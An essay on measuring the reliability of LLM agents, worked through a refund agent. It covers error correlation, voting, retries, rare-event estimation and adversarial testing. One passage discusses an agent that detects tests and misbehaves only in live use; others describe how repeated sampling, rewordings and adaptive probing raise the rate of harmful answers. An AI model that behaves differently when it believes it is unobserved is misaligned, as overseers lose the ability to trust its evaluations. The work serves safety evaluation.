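If two calls each succeed with probability 0.95, both succeed with probability 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If they always fail together, ρ is 1 and the probability is 0.95. If they never fail together, ρ is about −0.05, the lowest value possible for failures this rare, and the probability is 0.90. Independent calls give 0.9025, so dependence between reliable calls can help a chain much more than it can hurt it.

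In longer chains, the correlations between pairs of steps don't determine the answer. Lin and colleagues instead relate each step to everything before it. Let *p*ₖ be the overall success rate of step *k*, and *q*ₖ its success rate in runs where every earlier step succeeded, so that 1 − *q*ₖ is the hazard. Then

$$q_k = p_k+\rho_k\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1}\;\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)},$$

where *R*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that all earlier steps succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and the success of step *k*. The first square root is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 3 when only 10% are, so the same correlation matters much more late in a long run.

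### Chained questions and household tasks

Lin and colleagues built chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or trivia. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 150 chains in each of four conditions, with the questions in one shared conversation or in separate ones. Multiplying the model's stated confidences gave a predicted fraction of entirely correct chains between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the condition. The actual fraction was between 0.29 and 0.42.

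Overconfidence about single questions caused most of the gap between predicted and actual chain success. The model stated confidences of 0.90 to 0.98 but answered 73% to 79% of the questions correctly. In the mathematics chains with a shared conversation, the product of confidences averaged 0.840, the product of accuracies was 0.372, and the actual success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the prediction by 0.468, while ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.048. Only this condition showed a detectable correlation between errors (0.089), which Lin and colleagues warn could be a chance result among four tests. The questions were unrelated, so the experiment was very unlikely to find strong dependence.

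The steps depend on one another much more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A planning program computed the remaining distance to the goal after every step, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. Multiplying the separate step accuracies gave a 0.490 chance of 20 steps without an error, but the measured figure was 0.622. For 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, respectively.

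The direction agrees with the formula for positive correlation. The strength of the correlation depends on how a wrong step is defined. When repeated attempts at the same game were compared, which removes differences in difficulty between games, the correlation was 0.035 with the definition used here and 0.395 when every step had to make progress. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the first correlation was indistinguishable from zero and the second was 0.265. A team that wants to use such correlations first has to decide what counts as a wrong step.

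### Correlation and a rising hazard

Khanal and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They argue that positively correlated errors make long tasks exponentially less reliable than independent errors would. Their appendix assumes that each of *T* steps fails with probability ε and that the failures of any two steps have covariance ρε². It then states the bound

$$\Pr[\text{all succeed}]\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\varepsilon T-\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\Big).$$

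The coin example disproves this. If both steps succeed exactly when the coin lands heads, ε is 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 and ρ is 1. The bound is 0.29, but the chain succeeds with probability 0.5. The exact probability for two steps is (1 − ε)² + ρε², so correlation raises the probability of success, whereas in the bound it lowers it. The appendix correctly shows that correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps, but its conclusion that fewer runs are free of errors is wrong. If the average number of failures stays the same, concentrating them in fewer runs usually leaves more runs with none.

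This argument therefore doesn't support the paper's advice to prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate in training. But the advice reflects a real concern that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Whether this hurts reliability depends on when the confusion starts.

Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of an error when all earlier steps were correct, is 1% at every step, and one error makes all later steps wrong. A 20-step run then succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 0.818, exactly as if the errors were independent. They are strongly correlated, but this doesn't change the success rate because the later errors occur only in runs that have already failed. The later errors do lower the accuracy of the last step, measured across all runs, to 0.818. The product of all 20 such accuracies is only 0.12, so multiplying them would greatly underestimate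 the chain's probability of success.

When some requests are hard for every call, the hazard falls along the chain. In the earlier example, 10% of requests are hard, and each of the five calls fails on half of those.

| Call | Failure rate in all sessions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.3% |

The hazard falls because most hard requests have already caused a failure, so the sessions that remain are mostly easy.

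If the hazard rises along a chain, the chain does worse than its early error rate would imply. This can happen, for example, because a longer history confuses the agent even when everything in it is correct. With hazards of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, all five calls succeed with probability 0.858, compared with 0.951 if the hazard stayed at 1%. Such a rise is hard to detect because the hazard at each step can be estimated only from runs with no earlier error, and these become scarce. With a constant hazard of 5%, only about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps without an error.

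### Accuracy within long runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a rising hazard from 10,664 runs of nine models on four synthetic tasks, but the drop in step accuracy over long runs is not evidence of one. Average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of these runs to 0.44 in the last. This average appears to include steps after a first error, and the paper reports that agents rarely recovered from one. Even a constant hazard of 2% with permanent errors would lower accuracy from 0.90 in the first third of a 30-step run to 0.60 in the last.

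Mittal's tool-use task provides better evidence. The agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time, and the score depends only on whether it reaches the right node. If the hazard were constant, the success rate over 16 hops would be the square of the rate over eight, but the three largest open-weight models did worse.

| Model | Success over 8 hops | Constant-hazard prediction for 16 | Success over 16 hops |
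|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The scores look like fractions of 15, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.07 at four hops to 0.33 at sixteen, which suggests that something other than length also varied. The closed models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small models from 2024 or 2025, so the success rates don't describe current agents.

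Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are unusable. The paper gives an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 over eight steps and 0.24 over 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02 and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Averaging separate curves for good and bad models could produce such figures, but the paper doesn't describe that calculation.

### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. The models' average success rate on a single attempt was 76.3% for tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% for up to half an hour, 50.5% for up to two hours, and 52.1% for longer ones.

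They describe this decline as faster than a constant hazard would produce. They assume that the two-hour tasks have about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate equal to the model's short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeds on 22.2% of the two-hour tasks, below the predicted 33.0%, but eight of the ten models do better than predicted. On tasks twice as long, six of the ten do worse than predicted, though one of them only barely.

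The rule is also too pessimistic when tasks vary in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on half of its short tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 0.75. For tasks four times as long, the rule gives 0.75 to the fourth power, or 0.32, but the average would be 0.53 if each task's hazard stayed constant. Beating the rule is therefore not evidence that the hazard stays constant.

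The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Their partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. The shop will learn more from counting calls and measuring their hazards than from timing employees.

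The paper recommends dividing long tasks into short segments and argues that this could raise the success rate to that of short tasks, but that rate would apply only to each segment. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so four independent segments would all succeed only 74% of the time, below its 79.8% success rate on the longest tasks. Dividing a task helps only if something checks the segments and repairs the bad ones.

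### The recovery lemma

Bhardwaj's recovery lemma estimates the value of such repairs. If an agent complies at each step with probability *p* and recovers from a violation with probability *r*, then

$$\Pr[\text{no unrecovered violation in } T \text{ steps}]\ \ge\ 1-T(1-p)(1-r).$$

With the earlier values, *p* = 0.99, *r* = 0.95 and *T* = 100, the bound is 0.95, while the chance of no violation at all is 0.366.

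The bound is a union bound, so it doesn't need Bhardwaj's assumptions that violations are independent and that the chance of recovery is constant, provided that both rates are averages over complete 100-step sessions. It can fail if the shop measures the rates in short sessions and recovery becomes harder later. If *r* is really 0.6, the bound drops from 0.95 to 0.60. The measured violation rate also has to include any new violations that repairs cause.

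The lemma counts a session as a success once the agent is following the rules again, whether or not it finishes the task. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, 60% of Qwen's episodes with a wrong step later got back to the same distance from the goal as before the error, but only 10% completed the task, compared with about 78% of episodes without a wrong step. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agent used to undo the damage. Harder games may also produce both more errors and more failures, so these extra steps probably don't explain the whole difference.

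The refund agent has a similar limit of 20 calls, so it can also run out of calls if it recovers slowly. For a payment to the wrong account, *r* may be close to zero.

### Voting over a million steps

A vote can correct an error before the agent acts on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose every move, and the complete run contained no errors.

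Each call covered one move. Its prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

To see why this works, suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead, and swap the two answers throughout. The new sequence ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable. The vote therefore chooses correctly with probability

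$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

For a task with *s* independent steps, one raises this to the power *s*. The table assumes one error in every 1,000 answers.

| Required lead, *k* | Expected wrong moves | Probability of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,050 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | About 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | About 0.001 | 99.9% |

The rule is a form of Wald's sequential test that compares two answers instead of two failure rates. It needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) answers per step, or just over three in this example, so the puzzle takes more than 3.1 million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more than ten times as many calls.

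Asking for many moves in one call would cost much more, because two votes agree only if all their moves match. By the formula of Meyerson and colleagues, solving the puzzle with 10,000 moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much at this error rate.

The software also discarded badly formatted answers and those that reached 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. If only a share *v* of answers is usable, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*v*. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

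Such repeated errors are the main danger to a vote. If the model's most likely answer were wrong at one move in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and additional votes would only confirm the mistakes. In a check on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so this result is still compatible with up to a quarter of errors recurring. One move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

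The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt contains the correct strategy, a short description covers everything relevant about earlier moves, each move has one expected answer, and the model can be queried again without side effects. The paper acknowledges that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but the purpose was to test reliable execution.

For refunds, the shop could apply the vote to the label at the decision call. The candidate pays correctly with probability 0.93 and wrongly with probability 0.005. If every vote is an independent draw, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the wrong-payment rate to less than one in six million. But if the candidate always wrongly pays the same 0.5% of requests, the rate stays at 0.5%. The candidate's average failure rate is the same in both cases, so the shop cannot tell from it how much a vote will help.

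### Retries that keep the failed attempt

When an agent fails and tries again, its failed attempt often remains in the context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two success probabilities, *p*₀ for the first attempt and a lower *p*₁ for every attempt after a failure. The probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is then

$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

The evidence comes from a coding agent by the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model matches the figures if *p*₁ is 0.113, which would mean that an earlier failure cuts the chance of success from 76% to 11%.

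This is weak evidence that the old attempt caused the decline. Yang fitted one free parameter to one number, so a close match was certain. Differences between tasks explain the same figures equally well. If the agent could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others with probability 0.937 on every attempt, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang's other examples support this explanation. USEagent, which made fresh attempts without the old context, solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five. Five independent attempts, each with a 33.2% chance of success on every task, would be expected to solve 86.7%.

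Yang doesn't report a controlled experiment that retries the same failed tasks with and without the old attempt in the context. The paper's theorem that clearing the context always helps follows directly from its assumption that an old failure does harm. The paper's formula for the best number of steps per attempt is wrong, because fewer steps always increase the probability of success in its own model.

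Starting again with a clean context is still a sensible default, but Mittal found that success declined faster with the number of steps when agents lost history in the middle of an attempt. With only a window of recent history and a short carried-over state, the logarithm of the odds of success fell by 0.69 for every doubling of the number of steps, instead of 0.44. The shortened history may have left out work that the agent still needed. A fresh attempt can rebuild that work, as long as the database is also restored to its original state.

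### Repeated runs with an imperfect judge

Benchmarks often report whether at least one of several attempts succeeded. In actual use, a person or program has to choose the successful attempt, and sometimes chooses wrongly.

Suppose an agent prepares a refund but doesn't yet pay it, and its draft is wrong with probability *w*. A judge rejects a share *D* of wrong drafts and a share *F* of correct ones, and the agent starts afresh after each rejection. If all attempts are independent, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

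$$\frac{w(1-D)}{w(1-D)+(1-w)(1-F)},$$

however many attempts the shop allows. For *w* = 5%, *D* = 90% and *F* = 1%, it is 0.53%. More retries reduce the number of cases that go to an employee, but they don't make the accepted drafts any better.

If the agent always fails on the same requests, retries make the results worse, because each new wrong draft is another chance for the judge to miss the error. The table shows the share of all requests that end with a wrong accepted draft when the shop escalates a request after its last rejection.

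| Attempts allowed | Each attempt has a 5% chance of error | The same 5% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.53% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 3.3% |

The last column is calculated as if the judge's verdicts on repeated drafts were independent. If the judge always misses the same kinds of error, the figure stays at 0.50%. The shop should therefore test the judge on repeated attempts at difficult requests as well as on a random sample.

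An agent's confidence in its own work is a poor substitute for a separate judge. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 at the step where they made their first error. Llama's forecasts of success were worse than chance. When a moment from a successful episode was compared with one from a failed episode, the forecast was higher for the successful one only about 29% of the time. The number of steps taken so far predicted success much better, because failing episodes lasted longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, answered 71.7% of a set of research questions correctly, but its forecasts were already too high by about 0.25 on average early in its runs.

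Even an accurate forecast of failure isn't enough to decide whether to retry. Lin and colleagues compare the expected value of intervening with that of continuing. Two runs that are equally likely to fail can differ in this respect, because an agent can easily go back after opening the wrong file but not after sending an email to the wrong person.

### Giving credit for retries and votes

The simplest way for the shop to credit a repair is to test the agent with the repair switched on. The test results then reflect any dependence between attempts, so nobody has to assume independence. The shop could add the following items to its model clause.

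| Item | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Run | A run is the complete procedure, with all votes, retries and checks. The test scores only the outcome the customer receives. |
| Limits | The decision call uses at most nine votes, and each order gets at most two attempts. If these produce no decision, the order goes to an employee. |
| Side effects | The agent pays nothing and sends nothing until the vote and all checks are complete. |
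| Restart | A second attempt begins with the original database and without the text of the first attempt. |
| Judge | The judge is a fixed version, and the tester measures its errors on real failed drafts, including those from second attempts. |
| Repeated failures | The tester runs every failed order ten more times and reports how often each one fails again. |

The shop should give no credit for a score such as "at least one success in three attempts", because that score is valid only if a perfect judge picks out the success. It also should not calculate the benefit of voting from the average error rate alone. Changing the number of votes, the judge or the restart procedure should void acceptance, just as changing the prompt would.

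These requirements are practical. With three votes at the decision call, a refund takes about seven calls instead of five. If the agent's wrong-payment rate is 0.5%, the 3,720-run test will produce about 19 wrong payments, and rerunning each of those orders ten times adds only about 190 runs. If most of those orders succeed on nearly every rerun, the original failures were largely random, and more votes should help. If the same orders keep failing, the shop should correct the underlying weakness or send such orders to an employee.

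## Failures too rare or too deliberate for ordinary sampling

Rerunning failed orders is useful only if the test produces some failures. Suppose the shop wants at most one session in a million to send money to a stranger's account. With the zero-failure test, the shop would need about three million clean runs to establish this at a 5% risk. Those runs would cost about $90,000 at the three cents a run of Bhardwaj's trials, or $15 million to $45 million at his estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run. A test with the same risks of error as the 3,720-run plan would take about 37 million runs.

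### Why testing alone is not enough

Aviation engineers faced an even stricter requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. At ten inputs per second, ten hours contain 360,000 inputs, so each input may cause a failure with probability at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that just met the requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before first failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

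Developers usually repair faults as they test, and reliability growth models use earlier failures to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. Even if the model stayed accurate, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly, and a refund agent is closer to such systems than to a flight controller. If a run takes one minute, 1,000 copies can complete three million runs in about two days. Establishing a bound of 10⁻⁹ would take the same copies 5.7 years.

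Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much an observer can conclude from a period without failures. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a},$$

where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so after 10,000 clean runs there is an even chance of another 10,000. To have an even chance of a million further clean runs after the same test, the observer would need a *b* of 990,000. Nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior belief and almost none from the test.

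Repairs also become less productive as testing continues. In one set of failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time rose about twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the old one, so the tester has to run the repaired program for a long time to regain confidence in it.

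### Prior evidence and design arguments

Even a good development method's record of success gives only limited support for a strong prior belief that its next product will succeed. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and the observer knows nothing else, the probability of success in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini add that the rule assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

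Mathematical proof can give stronger evidence, but a proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its environment. If the shop's records contain the wrong account number, a payment program can follow its specification and still pay a stranger. Combining a good method, a proof and a test with no failures increases confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the increase to be far too small for the strictest requirements.

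Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing makes much longer tests possible, but errors in the test equipment or the grader then become the main source of doubt. Suppose the agent has an even chance of meeting the bound before the test, and there is a 1% chance that the grader misses every failure. However many clean runs follow, the chance that the agent does not meet the bound never falls below about 1%.

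*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The 2011 article also suggests using evidence that a simple component has no faults. Suppose a short program is meant to block any payment to an account other than the customer's own. Tests show that the agent attempts such payments in at most 0.1% of sessions, and reviewers are 99.9% confident that the program has no faults. A wrong payment requires both an attempt and a fault, so its probability is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million per session, provided that the agent's rate doesn't depend on whether the program has a fault.

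This figure combines a measured frequency with a degree of belief. If the program has a fault, its actual failure rate could be one in a thousand. To support the 99.9% under the rule for development methods, the reviewers would need a record of almost 1,000 similar programs without a fault, or some other strong evidence.

### Importance splitting

Rare-event methods make better use of each run by directing effort towards failures. Importance splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the rare event as a score *S* reaching a final level *L*ₖ, with lower levels on the way. Its probability is the product

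$$\Pr[S\ge L_K]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1}],$$

where *L*₀ is low enough to include every run.

Suppose an agent pays a stranger in three stages. It opens another customer's record in 1% of sessions, copies the account number from it in 1% of those, and sends the payment in 1% of those. The probability that a session ends in the payment is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The tester starts with 10,000 sessions, of which about 100 open the wrong record. The software saves each of these at that point and continues it 100 times with fresh random draws. About 100 of the resulting 10,000 continuations copy the account number, and the software continues each of these 100 times as well. About 100 of the last 10,000 continuations end in a wrong payment. The estimated probability of a wrong payment is the product of the three fractions, or about one in a million. Each fraction has a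 relative standard error of about 10%, so the product has a relative standard error of about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 34 million sessions for the same precision, while this method uses 10,000 sessions and 20,000 continuations.

This calculation treats the continuations as independent, so it understates the error if only a few of the saved sessions can lead to a payment. The method also requires the tester to restore everything that affects the next step, including the agent's context, the database and the simulated customer. At temperature 0, all 100 continuations could be identical. Most importantly, every failure must pass through the chosen stages. If the agent sometimes invents an account number without opening another record, the calculation omits those payments.

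### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the agent so that it fails more often, then corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of run *x* under the real agent and *q*(*x*) its probability under the changed one, the estimate from *n* runs of the changed agent is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the changed agent pays a stranger in 10% of runs, and each such run is 100,000 times as likely as under the real agent. Then 1,000 runs contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

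The average estimate over many such experiments is correct if the changed agent can produce every failure that the real one can, but a single experiment can be badly wrong. Suppose 40% of the real agent's failures are of a second kind, which has a probability of 0.4 in a million, and the changed agent produces that kind only once in a million runs. About 999 experiments in 1,000 would miss it and give an average estimate of 0.6 in a million. The remaining one would give an estimate of about 400 in a million.

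A low estimate is therefore not an upper limit as the Clopper–Pearson limit is. The tester could use the real agent in half the runs as a safeguard, but would still need about three million runs of the real agent to rule out an unforeseen kind of failure at the one-in-a-million level.

The tester must also be able to calculate both probabilities for every run, which usually requires access to the model's token probabilities. Weights from successive calls multiply. If reweighting one call increases the required number of runs by half and the calls are independent, reweighting five calls multiplies it by 7.6, and reweighting fifty multiplies it by more than 600 million.

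### Estimates for language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and the rare event was that a chosen token became the model's most probable next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input type to get reference values for events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 model calls.

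Two of the methods used importance sampling, with changed inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Two others extrapolated, one from the model's internal activations and the other from its output scores. The first split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, as if the parts were independent, which turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones. Importance sampling had the lowest average error, followed by the recombination method. Extrapolating from output scores was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token.

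The comparison used a loss of *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits an acceptance test, where underestimates are more dangerous. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using known probabilities, which a tester would not have for a real agent.

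Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. Their method, which applies splitting to the model's activations, had less bias than recombination. Recombination tended to overestimate, so it did better when the loss heavily penalized underestimates. Their method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and they attribute some large underestimates to a poor fit in its tails. Neither paper tests an agent or an output longer than one token.

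In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model would answer a given question harmfully. They added a fixed vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for this with importance weights. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded questions for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so it mainly covered probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or more. The paper also gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check against ordinary sampling.

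### Forecasts from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how the highest risk from any single request grows with the number of requests. They measure the probability *p* of a bad output for each request in a small set, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it. A straight line on this scale means that −log *p* for the riskiest request falls by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold.

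Suppose the riskiest of 100 refund requests typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent's magnitude has fallen from 4 to 3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 2.25 for 10,000 requests, which is a probability of 0.0056, and about 1.69 for 100,000, which is a probability of 0.021.

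The main experiments measured how likely Claude models were to give specific dangerous instructions. When forecasts used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000.

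The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler model. That is still too often for them to replace a test with a 5% risk of wrong acceptance, but a shop could use them to decide which requests to examine before release. Jones and colleagues also assume that the requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests and that nobody adapts them to the model's replies.

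### Repeated and adaptive attempts

A low average failure rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep this probability below 1%, the shop would need to show that each attempt succeeds with probability at most about one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

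Angell and colleagues tested the effect of repeated sampling directly by asking five models 313 harmful questions without any special trick. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples per question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes may account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of questions at least once, even if every answer were harmless.

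An opponent who learns from each reply needs far fewer attempts to find a rare failure than one who sends random requests. Suppose the refund agent fails only for one combination of return reason, payment method and delivery status, each with ten equally common options. A random request triggers the failure one time in 1,000. If the agent's replies reveal when each choice is right, the opponent can use importance splitting to find the right choices one by one, in at most 30 attempts.

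Even rewordings that are not designed as attacks can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues generated 25 such rewordings of each question. For one question, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. An opponent would need about 750,000 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer with the original wording, but only four with the worst rewording.

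### The worst case over schedulers

An opponent is one of the schedulers that a cautious specification has to cover. The worst-case failure probability is the highest probability under any permitted scheduler. With a complete model of the agent and a limited number of steps, one can calculate it backwards from the end of the session:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here *a* ranges over the choices available to the customer in state *s*, and *V* is 1 after a failure and 0 after a session that ends without one.

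Suppose a customer can accept the agent's proposed refund or object, up to twice. If the customer accepts at once, the payment is wrong with probability 0.005. After one objection this rises to 0.02, and after two to 0.08. The worst case from the start is therefore 0.08. If customers object 10% of the time at each opportunity, the average is

$$0.9\times0.005+0.1\,(0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.08)=0.0071.$$

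An agent tested with these customers would meet a 1% bound on wrong payments, but a customer who always objects twice would receive a wrong payment 8% of the time.

If the simulated customers always accepted at once, even a billion runs would provide no information about what happens after an objection. Two agents could behave identically in all those runs but completely differently when a customer objected.

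Testing with random customer choices limits how high the worst-case failure rate can be, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of choices grows. Suppose the customer makes ten yes-or-no choices, and only one sequence makes the agent fail. If the test makes each choice by coin flip, the agent fails with probability 1/1,024, just below 0.001, but a customer who chooses that sequence makes it fail every time. In general, if the test gives every option a probability of at least *c* at each of *k* choices, the worst-case failure probability is at most the tested probability divided by *c*ᵏ. To limit the worst case to 0.001 here, the tester would have to show that the failure rate under coin flips is below about one in a million. Customers write free text, so they have far more than two options at each choice.

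### When test and live conditions differ

A failure rate measured in testing also depends on the distribution of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the total variation distance between test and live inputs is *d*, the live failure rate can exceed the tested rate by up to *d*. A shift of 0.001 hardly matters when the bound on the failure rate is 1%. But if a new payment method accounts for one live request in 1,000 and always causes a failure, it raises a failure rate of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

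Silent updates make it hard to accumulate evidence from live use. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would need more than eight years to observe three million. The 23-day study by Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints, or about one change per endpoint every five months. At that rate, the shop's model would change about 20 times before the evidence was complete. The earlier results would count only if the shop could show that each new version was at least as safe.

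A model that recognizes tests is even harder to assess. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. Suppose an agent misbehaves only in sessions it classifies as live, and it classifies 50% of live sessions and 1% of tests that way. Its failure rate in live sessions is then 50 times its rate in tests, so a measured rate of 0.1% corresponds to 5% in live sessions.

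One proposal is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over a distribution wide enough to include every input the agent could receive in deployment. If this distribution gives each input at least a millionth of its probability in deployment, guaranteeing a failure rate below 0.001 in deployment requires a rate below 10⁻⁹ over the wide distribution. The paper that proposes this doesn't test it, and its methods for estimating such small probabilities have so far covered only single tokens.

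For now, the shop can make its tests harder to recognize by copying recent customer requests, using realistic dates and records, and making simulated payment tools respond with the same messages and delays as the real ones.

### Clauses to enforce outside the model

Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems so that their reliability does not depend on quantities engineers cannot determine accurately. In the shop's case, engineers cannot accurately determine the probability that the agent tries to pay a stranger, but the payment system can make the attempt harmless.

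| Clause | Rule outside the model | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays a stranger | The payment tool uses the account from the original purchase, and the agent cannot enter another | The stored account may be wrong |
| The agent never pays more than the price | The tool looks up the price and allows one refund per item | The price record may be wrong |
| The agent never reveals another customer's order | The database returns only orders belonging to the signed-in customer | Someone may have stolen the customer's login |
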